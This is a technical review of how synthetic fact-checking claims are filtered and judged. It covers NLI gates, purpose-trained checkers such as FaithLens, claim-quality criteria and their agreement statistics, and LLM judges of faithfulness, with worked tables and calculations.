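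Even a correct translation can reduce the word overlap between a premise and its hypothesis, because a translator who sees the two texts separately may choose different words for the same thing. A model that relies on overlap then predicts entailment less often. Artetxe and colleagues found that XLM-R trained on English labelled only 27% of the translated XNLI pairs as entailments, although a third of them are. Training on pairs machine-translated into Finnish raised the figure to 31% and also improved accuracy in the other languages, even though XNLI does not include Finnish. The model had apparently learned to handle translated text in general.

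That skill is of little use in a gate that checks claims like Mistral's, which the model wrote directly in Spanish from Spanish sentences. Artetxe and colleagues had Spanish speakers write 2,490 new pairs, and the advantage disappeared on them. XLM-R scored 81.0% with English training and 81.1% with Finnish. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites similar evidence from 2024 that models trained on translations adapt to the quirks of translated text.

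There is also a cost. The table gives XLM-R's accuracy (%) on four of the English Stress Tests.

| Test | Trained on original English | Trained on machine-translated Finnish |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 78.4 | 64.3 |
| Numerical reasoning | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| Distracting word overlap | 67.3 | 77.8 |
| Distracting negation | 61.2 | 68.5 |

Training on translated data made the model less easily misled by surface patterns but worse at handling opposites and numbers. A generator asked to write a false claim will often change a number or swap a word for its opposite, as Mistral did when it turned the highest point of three Colombian departments into the lowest. Laurer's mixture is more varied than the single dataset in this experiment and includes original English, so the decline may be smaller there.

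### Four kinds of difficult claim

**World knowledge.** In an invented example, a source places a shipwreck in the Philippine Sea and a claim places it in the Pacific. Anyone who knows the geography will accept the claim, but it is less clear whether an NLI model should, because definitions of entailment differ on the use of outside knowledge. Htet and Dras count "It is raining" as entailing "You need an umbrella", whereas *TRUE* admits only information in the source. One German pair in XNLI has a premise about a poor region during the Depression and a hypothesis that the Depression lasted more than ten years. The pair is labelled neutral, even if the reader knows how long the Depression lasted. Training on such mixed conventions makes the gate's answers hard to predict, and the gate will probably discard some good paraphrases.

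*TRUE* includes a summary that changes Phyllis Schlafly's age at death from 92, as given in the source, to 87. XLM-R scored only 57% on numerical reasoning, but that test requires some calculation, and a swapped figure should be easier to notice. A simple program that checks whether each number in the claim also appears in the source would be a sensible addition to the gate. It would raise false alarms when a claim rounds or converts a figure, so it is better used to flag claims for a second look than to reject them.

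In a Swahili pair from XNLI, the premise describes a plastic gun and the hypothesis says it is more durable than a metal one. The label is neutral because the premise doesn't mention metal guns. Many comparisons that Mistral invented to satisfy its prompt would also be neutral, whatever label it had intended. If the source gives both quantities, the inference model has to work out which is larger, which is again numerical reasoning.

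A hedge in the premise can prevent entailment. In the sample item from Laurer's dataset, the speaker of the premise "would not be surprised" if the Navy's top priority were a new carrier. The hypothesis states the priority as a fact, so the label is neutral. Entailment does hold when only the hypothesis is hedged, since "The Navy's priority is a carrier" entails that it may be a carrier. The gate was right to pass Mistral's "may have been" claim about the Elves as not-info, but such a claim is nearly useless for training a fact-checker. The Stress Tests have no category for hedges, so they don't measure how reliably models handle them.

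### Sources longer than a sentence

MultiSynFact's premises were single sentences. A longer source may not fit, because many of these encoders accept at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), who tested checkers on travel-company data in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, point out that the software cuts from the end of the combined text by default. The claim comes last, so when the source is long, the software can cut the claim that the model is supposed to check.

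Long inputs cause trouble even within the limit, since most NLI training data consists of sentence pairs. In an early attempt to check summaries, an off-the-shelf NLI model was right 52% of the time, hardly better than chance. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) fixed much of this by splitting both texts into sentences and scoring every source-summary pair. Its example has a four-sentence source and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence is unsupported. The entries are entailment probabilities.

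| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Maximum | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simpler version of the method takes the maximum of each column, which is the best support for that sentence anywhere in the source, and averages the maxima to get 0.67. The same NLI model gave the faulty summary 0.91 when it received both texts whole. The average is still too high to use as a gate here, because a threshold of 0.6 would pass the summary despite its invented sentence. Applying the same threshold to the lowest of the maxima, 0.04, would reject it.

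When the generated text is a single claim, there is nothing to average. Its score is the maximum across source sentences, so one false match can make it look supported. If each irrelevant source sentence had an independent 1% chance of wrongly scoring as support, a 50-sentence source would produce at least one false match 39% of the time. A second version of SummaC reduces the effect of single false matches by sorting each generated sentence's scores into 50 bins and learning a weight for each bin. It reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on good and on bad summaries) of 74.4%, five points better than earlier methods.

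Splitting also separates sentences that belong together. Neither "Curie moved to Paris in 1891" nor "She won the prize again in 1911" alone supports a claim that combines the two facts. Larger pieces help. Jing and colleagues score overlapping windows of the source and keep the highest score. Drchal and colleagues use passages of about a thousand characters and put the page title before each one. MultiSynFact's NLI model apparently lacked that context.

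### Checkers trained for the job

General NLI data contains few errors of the kind that text generators make, so developers began to create them, at first through mechanical edits. In 2020, Kryściński and colleagues trained a checker called FactCC on summaries that a program had altered, for instance by negating a sentence. DocNLI (2021) replaced words and names, as *TrueTeacher* (2023) describes.

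Mechanical edits produce wrong labels surprisingly often. Drchal and colleagues create refuted claims by replacing a name in a supported claim with another of the same type from the passage. One passage describes how Bogert and Appice joined Beck to form a band. Replacing "Bogert" with "Appice" gives "Appice joined forces with Beck", which is still true. Jing and colleagues instead asked GPT-4o to alter a fact, such as the price of a booking, or to add one that the source lacks. Training on such examples improved an NLI-based checker.

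*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several generations of these models and introduces a new one. The scores are macro F1, averaged over 12 English test sets covering material including summaries, retrieved documents and dialogue.

| Checker | Parameters | Training examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore (2023) | 355 million | 4.7 million | 75.6 |
| FactCG (2025) | 435 million | 52,000 | 78.2 |
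| ClearCheck (2025) | 8 billion | 82,000 | 80.1 |
| MiniCheck (2024) | 7 billion | 35,000 | 80.7 |
| FaithLens (2025) | 8 billion | 28,000 | 86.4 |

AlignScore recycles existing datasets from seven tasks. MiniCheck gets by with less than a hundredth as much data, which a very large model, Llama-3.1-405B, wrote for the purpose. FaithLens starts from FactCG's 52,000 public examples and discards almost half. A reasoning model, DeepSeek-V3.2, first reads each document and claim and writes out its reasoning, an explanation and a verdict. Each example then has to pass three filters:

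- The verdict must match the label in the original dataset.
- The explanation must make the correct label more probable to Llama-3.1-8B, the model that will become FaithLens.
- The example must be useful elsewhere. Si and colleagues group the data into clusters and take the central item of each as a probe. A candidate stays if showing it to Llama makes the correct label more probable for at least half the probes.

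The first filter is biased because it removes every example that DeepSeek gets wrong, and those are likely to be the hard ones. Si and colleagues recognise this, and the third filter is partly a remedy. A final reinforcement learning stage rewards the model for correct verdicts and for explanations that lead an untrained Llama to the correct verdict.

Filtering seems to have helped FaithLens. Without it, the average score fell by 5.2 points, from 86.4 to 81.2, even though the training set was larger. Removing only the label filter lowered the score by 2.9 points, removing only the diversity filter by 1.4, and removing only the explanation filter by 0.6. The combined gain is far larger than the gain of about half a point that MultiSynFact got from its second gate. However, all three FaithLens filters have the advantage of using labels supplied by the original datasets, so they are not reference-free.

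These checkers return only two verdicts, supported or unsupported. That is enough for screening summaries, but it doesn't distinguish contradicted claims from unverifiable ones. A pipeline like MultiSynFact's could use FaithLens to check its "supports" claims, but it would still need a three-way model to separate "refutes" from "not-info".

### What a gate costs to run

Laurer's NLI model processes 374 pairs adapted from FEVER per second on an A100. At that speed, it would take just under three hours to process MultiSynFact's 3.8 million claims. Si and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,200 items at $0.10 for FaithLens, on hardware that rents for $0.80 an hour, and at $15.30 for GPT-5.2, a leading commercial model at the time, with an average score of 86.1. Checking 3.8 million items of the same length would therefore cost roughly $320 with FaithLens and $48,000 with GPT-5.2. The NLI model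 would cost between two and three dollars at the same hourly rate. MultiSynFact's single-sentence sources are shorter than most of Si and colleagues' documents, so the actual costs for FaithLens and GPT-5.2 would be lower.

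## Claim quality and how it is scored

An NLI model checks whether a claim follows from its source, but it can miss other faults, such as the Spanish noun that Mistral invented. A supported claim can still be ungrammatical, meaningless out of context or unimportant. Filters for these faults assess the claim's wording, and they can only be as reliable as the human definitions of the faults.

### Five criteria

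Five criteria besides faithfulness come up repeatedly. *Claim Extraction for Fact-Checking* (Ullrich, Mlynář and Drchal, 2025) uses a Wikipedia passage about Mother Teresa, from which FEVER's annotators took the claim "Mother Teresa lived most of her life in India". That claim meets all five criteria, and each invented variant below fails exactly one.

| Criterion | A claim passes if | Claim that fails only this criterion |
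|---|---|---|
| Fluency | it is grammatical and intelligible | Mother Teresa live most of her life at India. |
| Self-containedness | readers can understand it without the surrounding text | She lived most of her life in India. |
| Atomicity | it makes a single assertion | Mother Teresa lived in Ireland and founded the Missionaries of Charity. |
| Objectivity | evidence could show it to be true or false | Mother Teresa deserved the Nobel Peace Prize. |
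| Worth checking | somebody has a reason to find out whether it is true | Mother Teresa lived in at least one country. |

A claim can be objective but false, such as "Mother Teresa was born in Dublin." Objectivity is harder to separate from being worth checking, because there is little point in checking a claim that no evidence can settle. The claim about the Nobel Prize meets the last criterion only in the loose sense that people care about it.

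Being worth checking is also the most subjective of the five. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, note that researchers have defined it by public interest, potential harm or relevance to a topic. Their system, Claimify, which uses a language model to extract claims from longer texts, only separates what can be verified with evidence from what can't. Even for this distinction, agreement among three annotators who marked whether sentences contained a factual claim started at a Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected measure of agreement, like kappa) of 0.44 and reached 0.72 after two practice rounds.

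### The human scale

Most later work on rating claims goes back to Wright, Wadden and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Scientific Claims for Zero-Shot Scientific Fact Checking*, who generated claims from sentences in biomedical papers that cite other work. They adapted a 2013 framework for scientific statements into four ratings:

- Fluency, from 1 to 3. A claim with some errors that readers can still understand gets a 2.
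- Self-containedness, 0 or 1.
- Atomicity, 0 or 1.
- Faithfulness, from 1 to 5. A 5 means that the source fully supports the claim and the claim is complete, and a 4 means that it is correct but leaves something out. A 3 goes to a claim that isn't wrong but that the source doesn't state, a 2 to one with incorrect information, and a 1 to one that has nothing to do with the source.

A claim is acceptable if it scores 1 for self-containedness, 1 for atomicity, at least 2 for fluency and at least 4 for faithfulness. This rule is lenient on grammar, so the MultiSynFact claim with a mangled *Großbritannien* and a wrong preposition would probably pass.

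The raters worked through the criteria in that order and stopped if a claim was unintelligible or not self-contained, since they couldn't judge the faithfulness of a claim they didn't understand. The figures for atomicity and faithfulness therefore cover only the claims that passed both of those checks.

Three annotators rated 1,049 claims that two generators had produced from the same 100 sentences. The first generator wrote a question about each named entity in a sentence, then turned the question and its answer into a statement. It produced 893 claims, of which 12% were acceptable. The second, a model trained on human-written claims, produced 156, of which 44% were acceptable. The first generator still produced more acceptable claims, 111 against 69, so a developer with a perfect filter would have preferred it.

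The scale has no rating for whether a claim is objective or worth checking, although Wright and colleagues say the latter is important. The omission probably did little harm with citing sentences, which mostly state findings that a scientist thought worth mentioning. It would matter more for claims from political speeches or product reviews.

### Four automatic tests

Ullrich and colleagues replaced the human ratings with existing language-processing models:

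- For atomicity, REBEL, a model that extracts relations, lists the pairs of entities that the claim connects. The claim passes if there is at most one pair.
- For fluency, a grammar-correction model called CoEdIT rewrites the claim. The claim passes if the rewrite is no improvement according to the Scribendi score, which combines the probability of each version under a language model with the number of edits.
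- For self-containedness, a model trained to make sentences understandable out of context receives the claim and its source passage. The claim passes only if the model returns it unchanged.
- For faithfulness, AlignScore rates the claim against the passage, and the claim passes at 0.5 or more.

Each test is a sensible approximation with obvious gaps. "Marie Curie married Pierre Curie and outlived him" makes two assertions but would probably pass as atomic because it connects only one pair of entities. Any claim in which REBEL finds no relation also passes. The self-containedness test can be too strict, because a claim about "Teresa" fails if the model merely adds "Mother".

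To validate the tests, human graders rated 1,110 claims that five generators had extracted from 40 passages. The agreement measure was F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). The last column below shows the F1 of a filter that passes everything, calculated from the share *p* of good claims. Such a filter has a recall of 1 and a precision of *p*, so its F1 is 2*p* / (1 + *p*).

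| Criterion | Good claims, according to graders | F1 of the test | F1 of passing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomicity | 98% | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Fluency | 90% | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Self-containedness | 91% | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Faithfulness | 84% | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Ullrich and colleagues take the scores as evidence that the tests are sound and usable at scale. But if "good" is the positive label, as it seems to be, three of the four tests score worse than using no test, and the fourth, AlignScore, scores only slightly better than using none.

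The tests may still be useful, because F1 is a poor measure of how well a filter removes bad claims. If 900 of 1,000 claims are good, a filter that passes 700 of the good ones and only 20 of the 100 bad ones raises the share of good claims from 90% to 97%, a gain many developers would welcome. Yet its F1 is 0.86, while a filter that does nothing scores 0.95. When nearly all claims are good, F1 mostly measures how many good claims get through. The share of bad claims that a test rejects would show how well it catches them, but readers can't calculate that share from the published F1.

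The pass rates show that the fluency test rejects too many claims. It passed 70% of GPT-4 Turbo's claims, whereas the graders considered 97% of that model's claims fluent. The two figures come from different samples (the automatic tests ran on all 444 test passages), but the gap implies that the test wrongly rejects about a quarter of the model's output. The test also ranked GPT-4 Turbo fourth of the five generators, while the graders rated it the most fluent. AlignScore, by contrast, seems too lenient. Its scores for the weakest generator averaged 0.88, while the graders found 76% of that generator's claims faithful.

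### When nearly all labels are the same

A shortage of bad claims also makes it hard to tell whether the human graders agree. The self-containedness ratings are an extreme case of this *prevalence effect*. Ullrich and colleagues had several people grade about 23% of the claims, and they report that all graders agreed on 97% of the self-containedness labels. Of two measures that correct for chance agreement, Gwet's AC1 was 0.85 and Krippendorff's alpha was −0.01, slightly worse than random labelling.

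These three figures can't all be right. With two labels, AC1 never assumes more than 50% chance agreement, so agreement of 97% would give an AC1 of at least 0.94. The paper gives 87% for atomicity, and that number fits the other two self-containedness figures much better, so the percentages may have been swapped. Invented ratings by two people reproduce both the alpha and the AC1:

| | Rater B: good | Rater B: bad | Total |
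|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: good | 864 | 66 | 930 |
| Rater A: bad | 66 | 4 | 70 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The raters agree on 868 claims, or 86.8%. Alpha estimates chance agreement much as kappa does, here as 0.93² + 0.07² = 0.8698. The observed agreement is slightly lower, so

alpha ≈ (0.868 − 0.8698) / (1 − 0.8698) = −0.01.

AC1 assumes that chance agreement is low when one label dominates. Its estimate is 2 × 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.1302, which gives

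AC1 = (0.868 − 0.1302) / (1 − 0.1302) = 0.85.

For building a filter, the annotation is less reliable than Ullrich and colleagues conclude. They consider alpha inappropriate for such unbalanced labels and rely on AC1, which is high because both raters call the same 864 claims good. The raters agree on only four bad claims, and about five would be expected if each had picked 70 claims at random. If graders can't identify the same bad claims, no automatic test can do well at finding them either.

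Alpha is very imprecise here because only roughly 255 claims had more than one grader, and if 7% of the labels were "bad", each grader would have marked only about 18 of those claims as bad. The graders may be more reliable than −0.01 suggests. Wright and colleagues, whose generators wrote far more bad claims, measured an alpha of 0.65 for self-containedness, 0.59 for atomicity and 0.53 for faithfulness. They had the same problem with fluency, where most ratings were 3, and reported plain agreement (83%) instead. A better remedy is to add more bad claims to the sample, such as ones a filter has rejected.

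### The case against atomicity

Metropolitansky and Larson leave atomicity out of their evaluation. They accept that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can be split into one claim for each state, but argue that splitting has no natural stopping point. "California implemented a plastic bag ban" could also yield "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists". They also cite several studies in which splitting claims did not consistently improve fact-checking.

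The second argument is stronger. "California exists" follows from the claim about the ban but isn't a separate part of it, so a rule could stop the division by splitting a claim only where one part could be true and the other false. That rule would give each state its own claim but would not add one for California's existence. It is useful in a labeled dataset, where a claim that is right about California and wrong about New York fits neither "supports" nor a simple "refutes", but it hardly matters for a summary that somebody will only read.

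### Does the missing context matter?

Human judgements of whether a claim is self-contained can mislead too, as Metropolitansky and Larson show with two examples. "John Smith supports government regulations" seems complete, but Smith said this on a podcast about electric vehicles, and a fact-checker who found that he opposes regulating AI might call the claim false. A claim that "the court" helped Bush become president by stopping the recount in Florida seems incomplete because it doesn't name the court, but only one court fits.

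Similarly, Wright and colleagues' raters accepted the claim "The herbicide inhibits EPSPS in the shikimate pathway" as self-contained, although it doesn't name the herbicide. In practice glyphosate is the only herbicide that works this way, so a fact-checker would still find the right evidence.

Metropolitansky and Larson test whether context missing from a claim would change the outcome of a fact-check. A language model first writes a second version of the claim with as much context as possible. The system then searches the web separately for each version and decides whether the evidence supports it. The original claim fails if one version is supported and the other is not. It also fails if both are supported but the evidence for the original doesn't support the fuller version. For example, a search for "Miller has been described as an architect" might return a page about a man who designs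 buildings, when the source meant the architect of an immigration policy.

In a comparison of four extraction methods with Google as the search engine, the extra context changed the verdict for 11.5% to 13% of claims, and another 8% to 10% failed because of the evidence. Claimify did best, with 80.6% of its claims passing, compared with around 78% for the other three. The model found something to add to 84% of Claimify's claims, so most of the missing context did not affect the verdict. The rewriting test rejects every claim to which a model can add something, so it will discard many usable claims if the model is thorough.

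Some of the changed verdicts are probably noise, since two searches can return different pages even when the added words are irrelevant. The Google version of the test also makes five queries for each version of a claim, so running it on MultiSynFact's 3.8 million claims would take up to 38 million searches. This makes the test more practical for checking a sample than for filtering the whole dataset.

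### Language models as graders of claims

An LLM judge can apply all the criteria through a prompt, without a separate model for each. In *Peerify*, Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) used o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, as the judge to choose a claim extractor for a benchmark of 800 claims from peer reviews of machine-learning papers. The winning extractor, the small open model Qwen3-4B, scored 0.45 for atomicity, 0.52 for self-containedness and 0.93 for fluency. The two competitors scored lower on all three.

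Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues treat the ranking as decisive and say little about how low the first two scores are. If the scores are shares of claims, about half of Qwen3-4B's output was not atomic or not self-contained, although the benchmark consists of claims described as both. Later clean-up may have removed some of these. The faults may be real, since reviewers write more tangled sentences than Wikipedia editors, but o4-mini may also grade much more strictly than the people who found at least 98% of each generator's claims atomic in the FEVER data. The human audits don't settle this, because people checked whether the pipeline could recognise equivalent claims (89% agreement) and whether its support labels were right (90%), but not the quality scores.

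The benchmark also classifies 444 claims as objective and 356 as subjective. Two language models labelled the claims against the authors' replies, and their labels differed on 41% of the objective claims and 38% of the subjective ones. The difference is small enough to be chance, but removing subjective claims would still leave some that are hard to check. For example, "The paper does not compare against baseline X" is objective, but checking it can mean reading the whole paper.

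Few studies directly compare LLM judges with people on claim quality. One is *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), in which two annotators used a 1-to-5 scale combining faithfulness and self-containedness to rate claims that a model had extracted from short passages. Their scores had a correlation of 0.74, and they settled the final labels by discussion and with the help of a third person. An LLM judge's scores had a correlation of 0.60 with those labels, which is respectable next to the agreement between the two annotators. In an older study, *Towards Explainable Fact Checking* (2021), two annotators who rated overall claim quality from 1 to 5 had an alpha of 0.54.

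The 2025 judge was later used to compare three extraction prompts over 6,000 items. Its correlation of 0.60 with human scores is good enough for comparing averages, but it is weak support for using the judge as a gate, because it leaves 64% of the variance in those scores unexplained.

### Scores that bunch together

Judges also tend to use only part of the scale. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 models rate a preferred and a rejected answer to each of 5,000 prompts, one answer at a time. On a 10-point scale, some of the strongest judges gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. The models rated whole chatbot answers, not single claims, but there is no obvious reason why judges would be more discriminating about claims.

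Judges that give mostly high scores often rate two answers the same. On a 5-point scale, Llama 3 70B scored the preferred answer higher in 50% of pairs, tied the two answers in 42% and scored the other answer higher in 7%. A 10-point scale reduced ties to 27% but increased the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order to 12%. Scores also varied when judges rated the same answer ten times with some randomness in the output. Even the most consistent judges gave their most common score only 70% to 80% of the time.

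This is a bigger problem for a gate than for a ranking. MultiSynFact's rule of "above 3" discards little if the judge seldom gives a 3 or lower. Requiring a 5 would discard more, but then whether a claim passes would depend on whether the judge gave it a 4 or a 5, which may change on a second run.

One remedy is to use the judge's probabilities for every possible score instead of the single score it prints:

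score = Σ *i* × p(*i*), summed over each score *i* on the scale.

Suppose a judge gives one claim a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, and gives another a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 3 with probability 0.4. It would most likely print 4 for both, but weighting each score by its probability gives 4.4 and 3.6. Girrbach and colleagues found that, for most judges, weighted scores were at least as accurate as printed ones at picking the better of two answers, with average gains of up to five percentage points. The weighted score is also the same on every run, and a developer can set the threshold between whole numbers.

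Some automatic judges compress the scale by avoiding high grades rather than by bunching scores at the top. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), 36% of human-assigned essay grades were in the top two of five levels, while each judge in one group of five put at most 9.3% of its grades there on any trait.

Judges differ in strictness, and correlations don't reveal the difference. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 12 judges on essays from ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. All had similar correlations with the reference grades, from 0.47 to 0.56, but the harshest and the most generous were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale. *MatrAIx* (2026) found a smaller gap on material closer to generated claims. GPT-5.5 and Claude received identical prompts and rated the validity of 1,000 facts that a model had extracted from online text. GPT-5.5 averaged 3.43 out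 of 5 and Claude 3.94. GPT-5.5 was more generous on coverage, so a single correction for strictness would not have made their scores comparable. Weighted scores don't solve this problem either, because they add decimals without correcting a judge that is too generous. A developer who changes the judge has to reset the threshold for each criterion, using claims that people have rated.

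## Language models as judges of faithfulness to a source

When language models judge faithfulness, access to the source matters more than the choice of model. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested three models at very different prices on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 English datasets in which people marked whether a document supports a claim. The models' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on supported and unsupported claims) was 56% to 59% without the document and 77% to 80% with it, compared with 50% for guessing.

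### Four prompt designs

In an invented example, the source reads "The museum opened in 1994 in a former power station. Entry is free on Sundays." A generator turns this into "The museum, which opened in 1994 in a former power station, is free at weekends." The source supports most of this sentence but doesn't mention free entry on Saturdays.

**One overall verdict.** A short prompt could read:

> Below are a source and a claim. Rely on the source alone, even if you know more about the subject. Reply SUPPORTED if the source states or clearly implies every part of the claim. Otherwise reply NOT SUPPORTED.

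The right answer is NOT SUPPORTED. A judge can easily miss the error because nearly everything else matches, and the single label doesn't show which part failed. Published prompts are longer, mainly because they include rules meant to settle borderline cases. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), for example, has the judge accept direct inferences from the source and additions that make no factual claim.

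**A checklist** has the judge answer several yes-or-no questions, such as whether the source supports every name and place, whether it supports every date and number, and whether the claim's scope matches the source's. The museum claim passes on names and dates but fails on scope. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) used five such criteria and counted a text as unfaithful if it failed any of them. Without the question about scope, a checklist might have passed the museum claim. But each extra question adds another chance of rejecting a good claim. If five questions each wrongly failed 3% of good claims, independently, the gate would reject 14% of them.

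**Splitting into claims.** The judge, or another model, first divides the sentence into "The museum opened in 1994", "The museum is in a former power station" and "The museum is free at weekends". It then checks each part. *HalluScan* (2026) scores a text by the share of its claims that pass:

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims = 2/3 ≈ 0.67.

As with SummaC's averages, a threshold of 0.6 would let the error through, so a gate meant to accept only fully supported sentences has to require a score of 1.

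The prompt can also include examples that people have labelled. These can be a fixed set about other subjects, such as a shop that opens on Mondays and a claim that it opens every weekday. They can also concern the same source. For instance, the prompt might include another model's sentence, "Weekend visitors pay nothing", with an annotator's note that only Sundays are free. That note makes the museum claim easy to judge.

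### When splitting helps

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compares judgements of whole summaries with judgements of their separate claims on four human-labelled datasets. The table gives average balanced accuracy (%). The general language models were given two different prompts for whole summaries, and the table shows the better result.

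| Model | Whole summary | Separate claims |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore (355 million parameters) | 58.3 | 65.2 |
| MiniCheck (355 million) | 62.5 | 68.8 |
| MiniCheck (7 billion) | 73.5 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 58.6 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o | 77.4 | 73.0 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 76.2 | 72.1 |

Splitting the text into separate claims raised the weakest models' scores by six to nine points and lowered the strongest models' scores by two to four. Splitting probably helps weak models notice a wrong detail that they would overlook in a long passage. Strong models probably find such details anyway and do worse because splitting removes context. The general models also received a different prompt for separate claims, so the prompt's wording may explain part of the change in their scores.

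*Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) reports that as researchers planted more errors in an answer, methods that checked its claims separately tracked the increase better than LLM judges did. But that test suits a score that drops with every error, and a gate only has to detect whether there is at least one.

On long texts, splitting claims into parts may help even good judges. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) describe a system their company sells, which asks several models separate questions about each part of a claim. On AggreFact-CNN, which pairs news articles with summaries of several sentences, it caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its component models alone caught 21. But on WiCE, a set of claims from Wikipedia, it accepted 71% of the supported claims, compared with 88% for the component model. In a sample of its errors there, it had often rejected fair paraphrases,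 or rejected claims because of a trivial missing detail.

### FaithJudge: examples from the same source

Tamber and colleagues obtained much larger gains with labelled examples. Their method, FaithJudge, relies on FaithBench, a set of 75 articles, each summarized by ten different language models. Annotators marked the faults in these summaries and sorted them into unwanted, benign (true but absent from the article) and questionable. To assess one summary, FaithJudge gives the judge model the article and the other nine summaries with their annotations.

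With the examples in its prompt, o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0%. The best earlier result was 68.8%, from the same model with an ordinary prompt. GPT-4o improved from 65.9% to 79.5%. These figures exclude benign and questionable cases. When Tamber and colleagues counted those cases as unfaithful, o3-mini scored 77.6% with the examples and 65.2% without them.

FaithBench exaggerates the advantage somewhat, because its creators chose articles on which earlier detectors had disagreed. On question-answering items from RAGTruth, which wasn't selected this way, the examples raised o3-mini's score from 81.6% to 85.4%. The nine examples may also help the judge guess by showing how often models go wrong on that article.

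Used as a gate, FaithJudge would still let through many errors on such difficult material. Of the 599 summaries that were clearly good or clearly bad, it passed 250, and 74 of those (30%) contained an unwanted error, compared with 66% before filtering. If only a fifth of the summaries had been bad and FaithJudge had made mistakes at the same rates, about 5% of those it passed would have been bad.

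FaithJudge needs human-labelled outputs for every source. That is practical for a leaderboard that reuses the same articles, but not for a collection such as MultiSynFact, which has hundreds of thousands of source sentences. FaithJudge is also reference-free only in a loose sense, since the judge sees other outputs that people have checked.

### Verifying the Verifiers: fixed examples and cleaner labels

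A fixed set of examples is much cheaper. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) wrote nine for *Verifying the Verifiers* and used them for every claim. They compared 12 language models with the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck on claims from 14 benchmarks, including all 11 in LLM-AggreFact. The examples improved every language model except one. GPT-4o's macro F1 rose from 83.3 to 87.3 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 67.2 to 73.9. OpenAI's o1, now an old model, scored highest at 88.7. The choice of examples made little difference for GPT-4o, which scored between 86.4 and 87.4 with four other sets.

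The examples seem to work partly by making judges stricter. On claims with vague or ambiguous wording, GPT-4o chose "supported" 83% of the time without examples and 57% of the time with them.

These scores depend on labels that Seo and colleagues cleaned. They had four language models label 1,749 items, and for about 40% of the items, at least one model disagreed with the human label. Three LLM judges then examined the reasoning behind each disagreement, and two annotators reviewed the 344 items that all three judges had approved. The annotators found 159 items ambiguous (9.1% of the total) and 117 mislabelled (6.7%). In the remaining 68, the model was wrong.

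In one item, a betting company explained that its offensive tweet was a joke and that it had meant no offence. Readers can reasonably disagree about whether this supports the item's claim that the company apologised.

The true shares of bad labels could be higher, because nobody reviewed the other 1,405 items. The measured shares also don't apply to the original benchmarks, because Seo and colleagues had already removed many claims that couldn't be checked out of context and balanced the labels.

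Seo and colleagues called the cleaned set ClearFacts and put the ambiguous items into a separate set, GrayFacts. The table shows how cleaning changed the macro F1 and rank of the top six models, none of which received examples in this comparison. The comparison leaves out the four models that had helped find the errors.

| Model | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) |
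| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 (6th) | 81.2 (6th) |

The cleaning method may partly explain MiniCheck's fall. A label could change only if a language model's verdict differed from it, so every correction moved the label towards that verdict. The annotators also read the model's reasoning before they decided. Leaving four models out of the ranking removes the most direct bias, but the other language models probably share many of their tendencies.

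The same selection probably explains why o1 scored only 9.4 on GrayFacts, far worse than guessing and below the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 13.5. An item could enter GrayFacts only if a strong model had disagreed with its original label, so strong models were bound to do badly when that label counted as correct. Seo and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks treat ambiguous cases differently, which may also be true.

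MiniCheck's weakness on multi-step claims is more convincing evidence for large judges. It scored 3.4 points below o1 prompted with examples on the LLM-AggreFact items. The gap was 10.4 points on HoVer, whose claims combine facts from several Wikipedia pages, and 15.8 points on CoverBench, which includes tables and structured data.

Some of that gap came from the training data. Seo and colleagues had a model extract a fact from one page, write a question about it, answer the question from another page, and combine the facts into a claim. Adding 25,200 such examples to the training data of an 8-billion-parameter checker raised its score from 75.6 to 81.0 on HoVer and from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench. It still trailed o1 by about four points on HoVer and nine on CoverBench.

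### Reasoning budgets and prompt wording

A judge can perform much better when it reasons before answering. Si and colleagues measured an average macro F1 of 76.8 for DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning and 84.4 with it. The gain was 18 points on one set of dialogue summaries but only 3.3 points on HoVer, whose claims take several steps to verify, so the gain doesn't simply grow with the number of steps.

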